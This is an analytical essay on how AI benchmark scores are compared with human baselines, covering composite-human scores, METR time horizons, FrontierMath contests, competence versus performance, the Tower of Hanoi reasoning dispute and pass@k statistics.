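On a hypothetical test of 200 puzzles, the average adult solves 20 per cent and a machine solves 45 per cent. Three specialists each solve half, and each one's half is random and independent of the others'. The chance that all three fail to solve a given puzzle is ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight, so between them they solve about 87.5 per cent. That is the score of the composite human, an imagined person who does every task as well as whichever real person did it best.

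| Standard | Human score | The machine's 45% by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Average adult | 20% | More than twice as high |
| One specialist | 50% | Slightly lower |
| Composite of the three specialists | 87.5% | About half as high |

A journalist could truthfully report any row of this table, but the 87.5 per cent in the last row is not any one person's score, because no specialist solved more than half of the puzzles. Treating it as one person's ability commits Papert's superhuman human fallacy.

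A composite's score also rises as the group grows. If each additional specialist, no better than the first three, solved half of the puzzles the others had missed, ten specialists would solve 99.9 per cent between them. The gain depends on how much their successes overlap. If they all solved the same puzzles, the composite would stay at 50 per cent.

### Professionals who finished the task

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people on 170 tasks and then gave the same tasks to models. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. OpenAI's o3, one of the strongest models tested, had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

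The human times for the longer tasks came from professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They had about five years' relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They made 558 attempts, of which 286 succeeded, or 51 per cent. (An appendix gives the same 286 successes out of roughly 460 attempts for the larger of the two sets of longer tasks, so the rate on that set may have been nearer 62 per cent.)

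Kwa and colleagues left the failed attempts out of the task lengths. They took the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person finished a task in one hour and another in four, its length was two hours, however many others had given up. They had no successful human times for 21 tasks, so they estimated those lengths themselves.

Kwa and colleagues left out failed attempts when estimating how long each task takes people. To include them, they would have had to work out how each task's success rate rises with time, which would have taken far more attempts. Many people also seemed to have failed for reasons that do not apply to models, such as boredom or interruptions, and METR's payment scheme had encouraged contractors to abandon a hard task and start another. But people who fail at a task would often have needed longer than those who finish it, so leaving them out makes the task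 look shorter than it is. The researchers acknowledged this bias, which is worst for the longest tasks and makes models look weaker than they are.

Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the professionals by the method they used for models. It was about an hour and a half, although METR had paid these people for up to eight hours per task. By that measure, o3 had already overtaken them. Kwa and colleagues considered the human figure artificially low because of the payment scheme, and warned against comparing it directly with the models' figures. Even so, professionals in this study often didn't complete two-hour tasks, whereas someone who reads that a model has an even chance of completing one may well imagine that professionals nearly always do.

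On seven of the longer tasks, all research-engineering problems, a model instead had to match the average score of experts who had worked on the problem for seven to nine hours to succeed. Weak attempts therefore lowered the score a model needed, whereas failed attempts on the other tasks did not affect the standard.

The professionals were also unfamiliar with the work. METR gave some of its own software problems both to outside contractors and to the staff who maintained the code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One fault took a maintainer 5 minutes to fix and a contractor 81. The models' success rates were about what the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. If METR had used maintainers throughout, the same models would have had much shorter time horizons.

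### The best expert and the combined teams

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) set a higher standard. It tested skill at choosing experiments and interpreting the results on eight machine-learning problems. The person or model under test described each experiment in words, and a separate AI model wrote and ran the code, so programming skill made little difference. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and paid them to study the relevant research beforehand. At least two experts tried each problem, and the best attempt became the baseline.

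This baseline is a small composite of people's scores, since different people may have done best on different problems. If three experts tried each problem and their scores followed a bell curve, the best score would average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean for such experts.

Anthropic's Opus 5.5 beat even this standard. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated that it used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. They averaged the model's six runs on each problem instead of taking the best one, which favoured the humans. The result is good evidence that the model outperforms a typical expert on problems like these, but weaker evidence about the best researchers in the field, who are unlikely to be among the two or three people per problem. Jaffe and Sherburn note that the figure depends on how skilled their experts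 were.

A mathematics contest shows how much an average and a composite human score can differ. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a 2025 competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to find a human baseline for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. About forty people took part, all strong undergraduates or specialists in some area of mathematics. They worked in eight teams of four or five and had 4.5 hours and internet access to solve 23 problems.

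Each team solved between three and six problems (13 to 26 per cent), with an average of 19 per cent. Together, the teams solved eight (about 35 per cent). OpenAI's o4-mini, then the leading model on the benchmark, solved five (22 per cent), more than the average team but fewer than the teams combined. Its lead over the average team was less than one problem, so the contest does not show which of the two was better.

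If each team had an independent 19 per cent chance of solving each problem, the eight teams together would have solved about 81 per cent of the problems (1 − 0.81⁸). They solved less than half that many, so they must mostly have solved the same ones. A composite of real people may gain much less from extra members than the composite of three specialists did in the invented example.

Epoch AI thought neither human figure was quite fair. No team had a specialist in all four of the advanced subjects, so the average probably understates what a well-chosen team could do. The combined figure allows humans up to eight attempts at each problem, whereas o4-mini had one. Epoch AI suggested that a fair figure for the contest would be between 20 and 30 per cent. Both figures also come from teams, and one person working alone would presumably have solved fewer problems.

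The contest also had a larger share of research-level problems than the full benchmark, 70 per cent against 40. Epoch AI reweighted the results to correct for this.

| | Contest problems | Reweighted to match the full benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | About 30% |
| At least one team | About 35% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 22% | About 37% |

Epoch AI used the reweighted figures to estimate a human baseline of between 30 and 50 per cent for the whole benchmark. But o4-mini had scored 19 per cent on the full benchmark, about half of what the reweighting gives for it. Epoch AI pointed this out and suspected that the easier problems in the contest were unusually easy for their level. If the method inflates the human scores by the same proportion, the corrected scores would be nearer 15 and 27 per cent.

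### Faults in published baselines

These studies at least describe their human subjects. Many evaluations do not, according to a review of human baselines that Kevin Wei and colleagues published in 2025. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, report that such reviews found widespread faults. Samples were small or consisted of whoever was easy to recruit, humans and models did not always take the same test, and researchers failed to report how uncertain their figures were. (Wei is also one of Romero's co-authors.)

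Each of these faults can change the result of the comparison. If the humans are all colleagues of the researchers, their average may be far above the public's. If people answer only the easier half of a test, a machine that takes the whole test will look worse than it is. Without an estimate of uncertainty, readers can't tell whether o4-mini's 22 per cent against the humans' 19 is a real lead or chance.

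*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological capabilities, cites another of the review's complaints, that developers may call a model "above human average" without explaining how expert the humans were. The standard would require developers to describe who the humans were, how they were recruited and encouraged to do well, and how their test differed from the model's. A developer who used no human baseline would have to justify that and offer some other comparison.

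Sometimes the people who wrote a benchmark's answer key set the human standard. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave 117 people questions from nine benchmarks, most of them about social and moral judgment. On average, people agreed with the official answers 69.7 per cent of the time. When they judged whether a remark was supportive, they agreed 45 per cent of the time, less often than if they had guessed. A machine with full marks on that benchmark would agree with whoever wrote the key and disagree with most of the people tested. Ying and colleagues recommend comparing a machine with the whole spread of human answers when the aim is to find out whether it thinks like people. They exempt subjects such as mathematics, where an answer can be correct whatever most people believe.

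### Proposals for a standard population

Several groups have proposed a single human standard for every test. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) recommend a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to an American high-school diploma. They want to cover a wide range of people, but they set a minimum education because they also want to know how machines will cope with real situations, which often call for knowledge learned in school. The humans and the machine would have the same instructions and tools.

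They would then report what percentage of the sample the machine outperforms in each of ten faculties, such as memory, attention and social cognition. They considered requiring a machine to match the highest human score in every faculty, but noted that the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to quantify. Percentiles avoid this problem and, unlike a maximum, do not tend to rise as the sample grows.

Burnell and colleagues return to a mild form of the composite when they combine the ten faculties. They write that a machine below the human median in even one of them "shows significant cognitive weaknesses", but most people would also show such weaknesses by this standard. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and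 scores followed bell curves, only one person in eleven would be above the median in all ten. (With that correlation, the chance for n faculties is 1/(n + 1).) It would be fairer to compare the machine's weakest faculty with the weakest faculties of real individuals.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a machine whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. It explicitly rejects "a superhuman aggregate" of everything that all such adults know and can do as the standard. A machine can score up to ten points for each of ten abilities, and it counts as AGI if it scores all 100. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories.

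*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of AGI, rates this one highly for specifying its reference class precisely. That seems generous, because "well-educated" could describe anyone from a school leaver to a professor. The sample general-knowledge questions cover the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture. Plenty of well-educated adults could answer one of these, but few could answer all three. Unless a machine can miss many such questions and still earn full marks, a score of 100 may require the aggregate that Hendrycks and colleagues rejected. Burnell and colleagues complain that existing benchmarks of this kind lack robust comparisons with human performance. Giving all the tests to a few hundred graduates would show how many points a well-educated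 adult gets.

Romero and colleagues use everybody. They measure the difficulty of a task by how rare success at it would be in the population of the whole world:

level = −log_B(p)

A task's level is −log_B(p), where p is the share of people who would succeed and B is the factor by which success becomes rarer with each level. If B is 10, a task that one person in ten can do is at level 1, and a task that one in a hundred can do is at level 2. A task that 4 per cent of people can do is at level −log₁₀(0.04), or about 1.4.

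An earlier version of the scale assumed that B was 10 for every ability. Romero and colleagues compared the levels that a language model had assigned to test questions with estimated success rates, and found that B varied widely. It was about 5.1 for knowledge and about 32 for volume, which reflects how long a task takes. At those values, one person in 26 could do a level 2 task if the difficulty lies in knowledge, but only one in 1,024 could if it lies in volume. For comprehension and expression, B was close to 1, which means that questions at higher levels were hardly any harder for people. A machine at level 3 in two abilities may therefore outperform a very different share of humanity in each.

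Nobody has tested a random sample of the world's population, so Romero and colleagues asked language models to estimate p. In one example, 19 per cent of the fifteen-year-olds in an international survey had correctly answered a question about a man's walking speed. The model had to predict how many people worldwide would answer it correctly, allowing for differences in age, health and schooling, and for what people forget after leaving school.

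To check such predictions, Romero and colleagues gave language models the results of one subgroup of test takers, such as the women or the people from one country, and asked the models to predict the results of everyone who took the test. The average error was 3 to 4 percentage points on a set of reasoning puzzles and 12 to 16 points on an international test of school mathematics and science. On the international test, the correlation between predicted and actual success rates was only about 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroups' unadjusted success rates had a correlation of about 0.83 with the actual ones, so by this measure they were better estimates than the models' predictions.

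Small errors matter most for hard tasks. If a model predicts 53 per cent when the truth is 50, the level changes by less than 0.03 (with B at 10). If it predicts 4 per cent when the truth is 1, the level drops from 2 to 1.4. The check also covers only people who took the tests, although the method is meant to describe people who did not. Romero and colleagues report that errors grew with cultural distance, and they warn that the models' Western bias may carry over into the scale. It is also somewhat circular to use language models to estimate the human standard that will be used to judge them.

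If the estimates of p were reliable, researchers could place nurses, graduates and machines on the same scale, whoever the standard humans were. Readers could then make whichever comparison they needed. Romero and colleagues compare the scale to the metre, whose exact length hardly matters once everyone uses it.

### Which class suits which question

An employer considering replacing workers with a machine should compare it with the people who would otherwise do the job, taking into account their knowledge of the workplace and their failures. For faults in its own code, METR would want to use the 5 minutes its maintainers take, while a company with no maintainers would want to use the contractor's 81 minutes. Times from successful attempts alone are misleading because the employer also pays for failed ones. If each attempt takes two hours and half fail, the employer pays for about four hours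 of labour per finished task. A composite is a fair standard only if the employer could hire the whole team. Hendrycks and colleagues say they do not measure specialised, economically valuable know-how, so an employer cannot use their score for this comparison.

To judge whether a machine is dangerous, it is not enough to know that it performs above the human average, because the right comparison depends on who might misuse it. If the worry is amateurs, its advice may be dangerous as soon as it is much better than what they can find for themselves, even if every specialist would still beat it. The most direct evidence comes from uplift studies, which compare how well people do with and without the machine. If the worry is a government or a large criminal group, the standard should be a team with a specialist for each step, because such an organisation can assemble one. The composite human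 is most useful as a standard here. But a machine that scores below the composite may still be dangerous, because it may make the team faster or replace its scarcest member.

Attributing intelligence requires a different standard again. If we already agree that ordinary adults have general intelligence, the standard can require only what nearly all of them can do. The median is too high a bar, because half of them are below it. Completing a single ARC-AGI-3 environment that most testers failed to complete could not be a requirement. A score close to zero across all the environments would be better evidence against a machine, provided that nearly every adult would do better. As Romero and colleagues point out, the whole population of the world would be too easy a standard, since it includes babies.

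The parity reply therefore uses roughly the right people as the standard when the dispute is about intelligence, but the wrong people when it is about work or danger. If a hospital's new machine reads X-rays worse than its radiologists do, it doesn't help that most people cannot read them.

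## When a failure shows a lack of ability

The argument from human success also needs evidence for premise (3), that no machine does X, and critics usually cite tests that machines have failed. But people sometimes fail tests of abilities they have, so a failed test does not always show that a machine cannot do X.

### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, the behaviour someone actually shows. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in 1965. A tired native speaker of English may say "swimmed", although she knows the past tense of "swim". She may also get lost in a sentence with several nested clauses because she can't keep all of it in mind. But if she fails to understand Mandarin, it is because she doesn't know any.

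A failure is stronger evidence that someone lacks an ability when people who have the ability rarely fail the test. Suppose people without the ability always fail, and people with it fail 5 per cent of the time. A failure then favours the hypothesis that the ability is missing by 20 to 1. If confusing instructions raise the failure rate among people with the ability to 50 per cent, the ratio drops to 2 to 1. Repeating the test adds little evidence if the same obstacle is present every time, because the results are not independent.

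In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone urged researchers to apply the distinction to machines and make "species-fair" comparisons, as psychologists already try to do with infants and animals. In experiments, for example, babies stared longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface, apparently because they expected it to fall. So when babies drop their toys, the reason may be poor control of their hands rather than ignorance that things fall.

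In one of Firestone's examples, image-recognition networks confidently label patterns as familiar objects when people see nothing meaningful in them. A network might call a pattern of grey bars a crossword puzzle. A person can say that it is only a pattern, but the network has to choose from a fixed list of labels. Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone therefore restricted people in the same way, showing them each pattern with the network's label and one or more others from its list. People chose the network's label more often than chance would predict. Marin Dujmović and colleagues later found that this agreement was weak and depended heavily on which other labels were offered. The restriction probably explains only part of the difference between people and networks.

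Fair testing can also confirm that a difference is real. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so in the 1970s researchers tried to teach a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky American Sign Language. He learned some signs but never mastered the grammar. Firestone describes a similar case among machines. Junkyung Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same, and all nine performed at or near chance. On one version of the task, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. The list of labels can't explain this failure, because both people and networks could answer only "same" or "different".

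Firestone concluded that this difference was deep, but he limited the conclusion to networks of that design. He also cited work in which a different design had solved the problem, though inefficiently. A failure that persists under fair testing is good evidence about the kind of machine tested, but much weaker evidence about what other machines could do.

### Anthropofabulation

A comparison may also go wrong because the critic overrates people. Cameron Buckner introduced the term anthropofabulation for this in a 2013 paper on animal psychology. It means defining a mental ability by its human form while also exaggerating how well humans perform. The exaggeration is much the same as Papert's superhuman human fallacy.

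In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021), Buckner describes how the habit distorted comparisons between children and chimpanzees. Some researchers tested children on a caregiver's lap but tested chimpanzees behind Plexiglas with human strangers, so only the children were dealing with their own species. Researchers who believed that human intelligence needs no help from its surroundings easily overlooked how much help the children got.

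Buckner argues that the same bias lies behind the common criticism that neural networks need far more training examples than people do. ImageNet, a standard collection for training image-recognition networks, contains 14 million labelled pictures. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had played over 100 million games against versions of itself, while Lee could not have played more than 50,000 in his life.

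According to Buckner, critics undercount the examples humans learn from. They might count an infant's ten minutes with a new toy as one example. But human vision takes in about ten to twelve separate images a second, which makes 6,000 to 7,200 views of the toy. The brain also replays experiences during sleep, so Buckner suggests that a fair count might be in the tens of thousands.

This is a good answer to anyone who counts the toy as a single example, but Buckner's count may be too high. Successive views of one toy are nearly identical, so an infant probably learns less from them than from the same number of pictures of different toys. Networks also go through their training pictures many times, and if repetitions count for the infant, they should count for the network too. The answer is weakest for Go, since Lee would have had to replay each of 50,000 games 2,000 times to reach 100 million.

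Buckner is more convincing about learning from a single example. Critics note that people can learn to recognise and draw a new handwritten character after seeing it once. When a network does something similar, they object that it had extensive training beforehand. Buckner replies that the people had already had years of practice with other characters.

### Slips and inabilities

*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) argues that researchers apply the distinction between competence and performance one-sidedly. We accept that a student who fails an exam may have known the answers and panicked, and that one who passes may have cheated. With language models, researchers readily suspect that a success doesn't reflect real competence, but they tend to treat a failure as a lack of ability.

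Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet the standard of success under fair testing conditions. This definition lets them apply the term to machines without deciding whether machines know anything. They also describe several ways a test can hide a model's competence.

A model may fail a test of an ability it has because the test also requires another skill. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested models' sensitivity to grammar in two ways. They asked which of two sentences was better English, and they checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to "every child has studied" than to "every child have studied". Models often did better on the second test, because answering questions about grammar takes an additional skill. A test may also allow too little computation. Models often solve a problem when they can write out intermediate steps but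 fail when they must answer at once, much as a student may need pen and paper. Finally, one process inside a network may interfere with another. In one experiment, a network had already developed a general method for a kind of addition, but answers it had memorised earlier continued to spoil its results.

It is sometimes unclear whether a task's demand is part of the ability being tested or extra to it. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models could match or beat the average person at letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then repeated such puzzles with the alphabet in a shuffled order, and the models did worse. Lewis and Mitchell inferred that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting, which language models did badly without a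 tool such as code execution. Millière and Rathkopf add that people also have to keep track of positions, but can do so easily with the new alphabet in front of them. Experiments can't settle this dispute until the two sides agree whether keeping track of positions is part of reasoning by analogy.

People are often right to be suspicious of a model's successes, since it may have seen the answers in training. But that is no reason to assume that its failures show a lack of ability. A failure should count more against a model than against a person only if a competent model would fail the test less often than a competent person. Models don't get bored or tired, which a critic might say makes them less likely to fail, but they also face obstacles that people don't.

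The defender can't excuse every failure either, or no test could count against a machine. An excuse is a hypothesis about what went wrong, and researchers can check it by removing the supposed obstacle and testing again.

### Nested sentences

In 2022 Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at DeepMind, made a check of this kind. *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and Hupkes, 2021) had tested four language models on sentences with one clause inside another. In a sentence such as "The letters that the girl writes are long", the inner verb must agree with "girl", although "letters" comes first. The models were nearly perfect at this, and did better than people had in earlier research. But when the inner clause was three words longer, as in "The letters that the girl beside the windows writes are long", they scored below the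 50 per cent expected from guessing. People did better than the models on these longer sentences.

Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions and 40 practice trials with feedback, while the models had seen only the test sentences. He gave a larger model, Chinchilla, a short prompt containing two or eight example sentences before each test. Millière and Rathkopf report that language models tested this way did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. Lampinen also re-examined the human data and found that people may have been no better than chance at the hardest sentences at first. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, likewise concludes that people may need some experience with the task before they do well on the most complex cases.

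Most of the model's competence must have been there before it saw the examples, because eight sentences can hardly teach anyone English grammar. The objection that the examples taught the ability instead of revealing it also applies at least as strongly to the people, who had more practice. Lampinen's result shows that the original comparison was unfair and that not all language models share the failure. It doesn't show that the four earlier models had a hidden ability, because his model was much larger than those four.

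### The Tower of Hanoi

The best-known recent dispute of this kind began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple published a study of reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long working before they answer. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave such models four kinds of puzzle that could be made steadily larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a stopping place. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes

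2ⁿ − 1 moves.

Five disks need at least 31 moves, and eight need at least 255. Each model had 25 attempts at each size. The main models could write up to 64,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, but almost always failed with eight. The other reasoning models' accuracy also collapsed beyond some size. As the puzzles grew, the models at first wrote more working, but near that size they began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues then put a procedure for solving the puzzle into the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it, but the models still failed at about the same size.

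The Apple researchers did not test people. The comparison with humans came from commentators such as Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, he wrote that a bright and patient seven-year-old can do the puzzle with practice. He also passed on an anonymous X user's reply that people fail too, and agreed that many go wrong with eight disks.

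Neither side gave figures for people. A child also normally has an easier task than the models, because she moves real disks and can see where they all are. The models had to write out the complete list of moves with only their own text to refer to. A fair comparison would require people to write down all 255 moves without touching a disk.

The marking was also strict, since a solution with one wrong move counted as a failure. If a model gets each move right 99 per cent of the time, it will complete 31 moves correctly in 73 per cent of attempts, 127 moves (seven disks) in 28 per cent and 255 moves in only 8 per cent. The success rate can therefore fall steeply as solutions get longer, even if the model's ability to choose each move stays the same.

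But occasional slips cannot explain the whole collapse. Marcus puts Claude's success rate with seven disks at less than 80 per cent. If it was 75 per cent, and slips were equally likely at every move, the rate with eight disks should have been about 56 per cent, but it was close to zero.

#### The dispute over output limits

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, suggested that the models had run into limits on the length of their answers. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens and one for 13 takes about 82,000, which is more than the models were allowed. But eight disks need only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. Marcus, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, pointed out that this is well within the limit, and Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit.

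Lawsen's fallback argument was that the models stop early anyway. In someone else's repetition of the experiment, a model broke off its list "to avoid making this too long". A student who writes "and so on" after showing the pattern hasn't shown that they can't continue, so this would be a reasonable excuse if it covered most of the failures, but it doesn't cover wrong moves. Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks, although it could get past move 100 with ten.

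Lawsen also asked several models for a short computer program that would print the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a precise estimate. Marcus objected that such programs are available on the web, and compared the models to a student who uses mathematical software in an exam meant to test her understanding of calculus. He is right that a model could reproduce a program without understanding it. Still, "solving the Tower of Hanoi" can mean producing a general method or carrying it out move by move. The models could produce the method, wherever they got it, but could not reliably carry it out themselves.

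In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus dismissed Lawsen's comment as a joke full of errors. The comment did begin as a joke, and Claude Opus, another Anthropic model, wrote most of it. A later version corrects some of the mathematics. But the comment makes one sound objection to a different puzzle in the study, in which pairs of people must cross a river. No one can solve the puzzle with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet Shojaee and colleagues counted the models' answers as failures. This mistake does not affect the Tower of Hanoi results, or Claude's failure to get three pairs across the river, which takes 11 moves.

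#### Whether human limits excuse a machine

Marcus accepted that people have trouble with long puzzles but denied that this excuses the same failures in machines. He argued that people invented computers to do long calculations without mistakes, and that AGI should combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability. He added that Herbert Simon had solved the Tower of Hanoi with a program in 1957.

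This is a reasonable standard for useful machines, but it differs from the argument from human success. If many people fail at eight disks, general intelligence cannot require reliable success at eight disks. A machine that fails may fall short of the AGI Marcus wants without lacking any ability that people have.

Two other replies are more relevant to whether machines lack a human ability, because they concern the cause of the failure, which a comparison of success rates leaves open. Marcus noted that people often fail because they run out of memory, and he thought that a machine with gigabytes of memory should not fail for that reason. Iman Mirzadeh, a lead author on the Apple study, told him they were arguing that the models' working was not logical, not that humans have no limits. His reason was that the models could not follow a procedure even when they were given it. But to show that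 people are different, Mirzadeh would need evidence of how well they follow the same written procedure.

#### Later results

All the models in the Apple study date from early 2025 or before. Marcus mentioned a report that o3-pro, a newer OpenAI model, could sometimes solve at least one of the puzzles, and a reader of his first article claimed success with nine disks. Such reports are weak evidence, because people are more likely to post a success than a failure.

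In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues reported that their system had solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. They gave a language model the strategy and the current position, asked it for one move at a time, and chose each move by a vote among repeated answers. Because the researchers supplied the strategy and software kept track of the disks, the result is weak evidence about whether the model could plan a solution. But it does show that a model can follow the procedure reliably when it doesn't have to produce the whole list of moves in one answer. The failures in the Apple experiment that supplied the procedure therefore look more like difficulty sustaining a long sequence than an inability to apply the rule.

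### What the parity reply can show

Suppose careful tests found that people and a model each solved 40 per cent of some set of puzzles. The parity reply would then be correct, and these scores would not show that the model was below human level. But the reply would not show that the model had the ability. If two learners both fail a driving test, perhaps neither can drive.

Equal scores can also have different causes. In the table, which uses invented figures, a person and a model start with the same score, and then the researcher changes the test.

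| Test | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt at each puzzle | 40% | 40% |
| At least one success in three attempts | 78% | 40% |
| More time and space for notes | 90% | 40% |
| Same puzzles in different words | 40% | 10% |

The person fails different puzzles each time, so she has a 78 per cent chance of solving any given puzzle at least once in three attempts (1 − 0.6³). With more time and notes she solves nearly all of them, which suggests that she had the ability and failed because of slips. The model always fails the same puzzles, and it also fails most of the others when they are reworded. It may have learned the answers to some familiar puzzles without learning how to solve the rest. It could just as easily be the model that needs only more computation and the person who has never learned the method. We cannot tell which is the case from the first row alone.

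*Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* takes Marcus to be arguing that GPT, OpenAI's language model, has no working model of the world because it makes ridiculous mistakes that no human would make. The post replies with a five-year-old's answers to Marcus's test questions. If a child's answers are equally silly, then some humans do make such mistakes. But the child may make them because she doesn't yet understand the subject, and the same may be true of the machine. We expect her to understand it later because nearly all children do. We would need separate evidence to expect the same of the machine.

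Even a machine that scores higher than people on a test may lack the ability the test is meant to measure. In an essay named after the 2024 *Nature* headline *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, Melanie Mitchell warned that a machine can beat humans on a benchmark named after a general ability without beating them at that ability. A benchmark called "reading comprehension" may test only a small part of what people do when they read. The questions, or very similar ones, may have been in the machine's training data. The machine may also rely on a shortcut. One system that seemed to recognise skin cancer in photographs relied partly on whether a ruler was present, since rulers appeared more often in pictures of malignant tumours. A high score may also predict success outside the test less well for machines than for people.

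Mitchell's point about names applies to failures too. A critic who reads that a model failed a test of "reasoning" should find out what the model had to do, because the test may mostly have measured whether the model could copy out 255 moves without a mistake.

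## One person, one model or a whole population

The word "machines" is as vague as "humans" in the claim that humans can do X and machines cannot. "Machines" could mean one model answering once, one model run many times, a model with extra software, or every model in existence.

A mathematics test from October 2026 shows how much the choice matters. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems 24 hours to solve ten problems.

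| What counts as "the machine" | Problems solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 | 0 of 10 | About $2,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 7 of 10 | $36 |
| ProofCouncil, a harness built on Astra | 9 of 10 | $1,888 |
| At least one of the five systems | 10 of 10 | |

The last row is the machine equivalent of the composite human. Mathematicians would also score ten out of ten by the same rule, since humans had already solved the problems.

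### The best of billions against a few runs

When people say that humans can make discoveries like relativity and machines cannot, they are often comparing everyone who has ever lived with a few runs of one or two systems. The difference in numbers favours the humans, and for very rare achievements the advantage is extreme.

Suppose that a random person and a single run of a model each have one chance in a billion of making a great discovery. Among eight billion people, the chance of at least one discovery is about 99.97 per cent. In 1,000 runs, it is about one in a million. An observer would conclude that humans can make great discoveries and the model cannot, although a person and a run are equally likely to succeed.

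Real models may well be worse than people at making great discoveries, but a few failed runs are almost no evidence of it.

### At least one success in k attempts

The same arithmetic can also flatter machines. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is called pass@k:

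pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 5 per cent chance of success on each attempt (p = 0.05), its chance of succeeding at least once in fifty independent attempts (pass@50) is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 per cent. A company that runs the model fifty times will probably be able to announce that AI can do the task, but a customer who asks once has a 95 per cent chance of failure. At $300 an attempt, the fifty runs would cost $15,000.

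Someone must also find the correct answer among the fifty. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* compares a model that generates several solutions and keeps the best to a group of students who work separately and submit only their best solution. Human contestants would probably score higher too if the rules allowed this.

Researchers have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of runs. Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI warned in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) that putting the observed success rate into the formula gives too low a figure on average. If a model succeeds once in ten runs, the formula gives 41 per cent for five attempts. Chen and colleagues instead work out how often five of those ten runs, chosen at random, would include the success, which is 50 per cent. For c successes in n runs, their estimate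 is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that the runs must be independent attempts at the same task. A person can't easily supply such attempts, because she remembers the first when she makes the second.

*Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) explains that a benchmark's pass@k is the average over all its problems. This average depends on how the model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt varies from problem to problem. One model might have a 5 per cent chance on each of 100 problems, while another always solves five of them and never solves the rest. Both average 5 per cent with one attempt per problem. With fifty attempts, the first averages 92 per cent and the second still averages 5 per cent.

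### The Erdős problems

The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, argues that the claim that AI can do research mathematics can't be tested until someone specifies which tools, which problems, how much money, how much human supervision and what success rate it refers to. He complains that people announce successes but not failures, and often leave out the number of attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a database from January 2026 that recorded both successful and failed attempts at problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Only 1 to 2 per cent of the attempts had succeeded.

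Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". To supply the denominator, they fixed a list of 68 conjectures in advance, all open in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the conjectures he thought most interesting and difficult. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. It had one attempt at each, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

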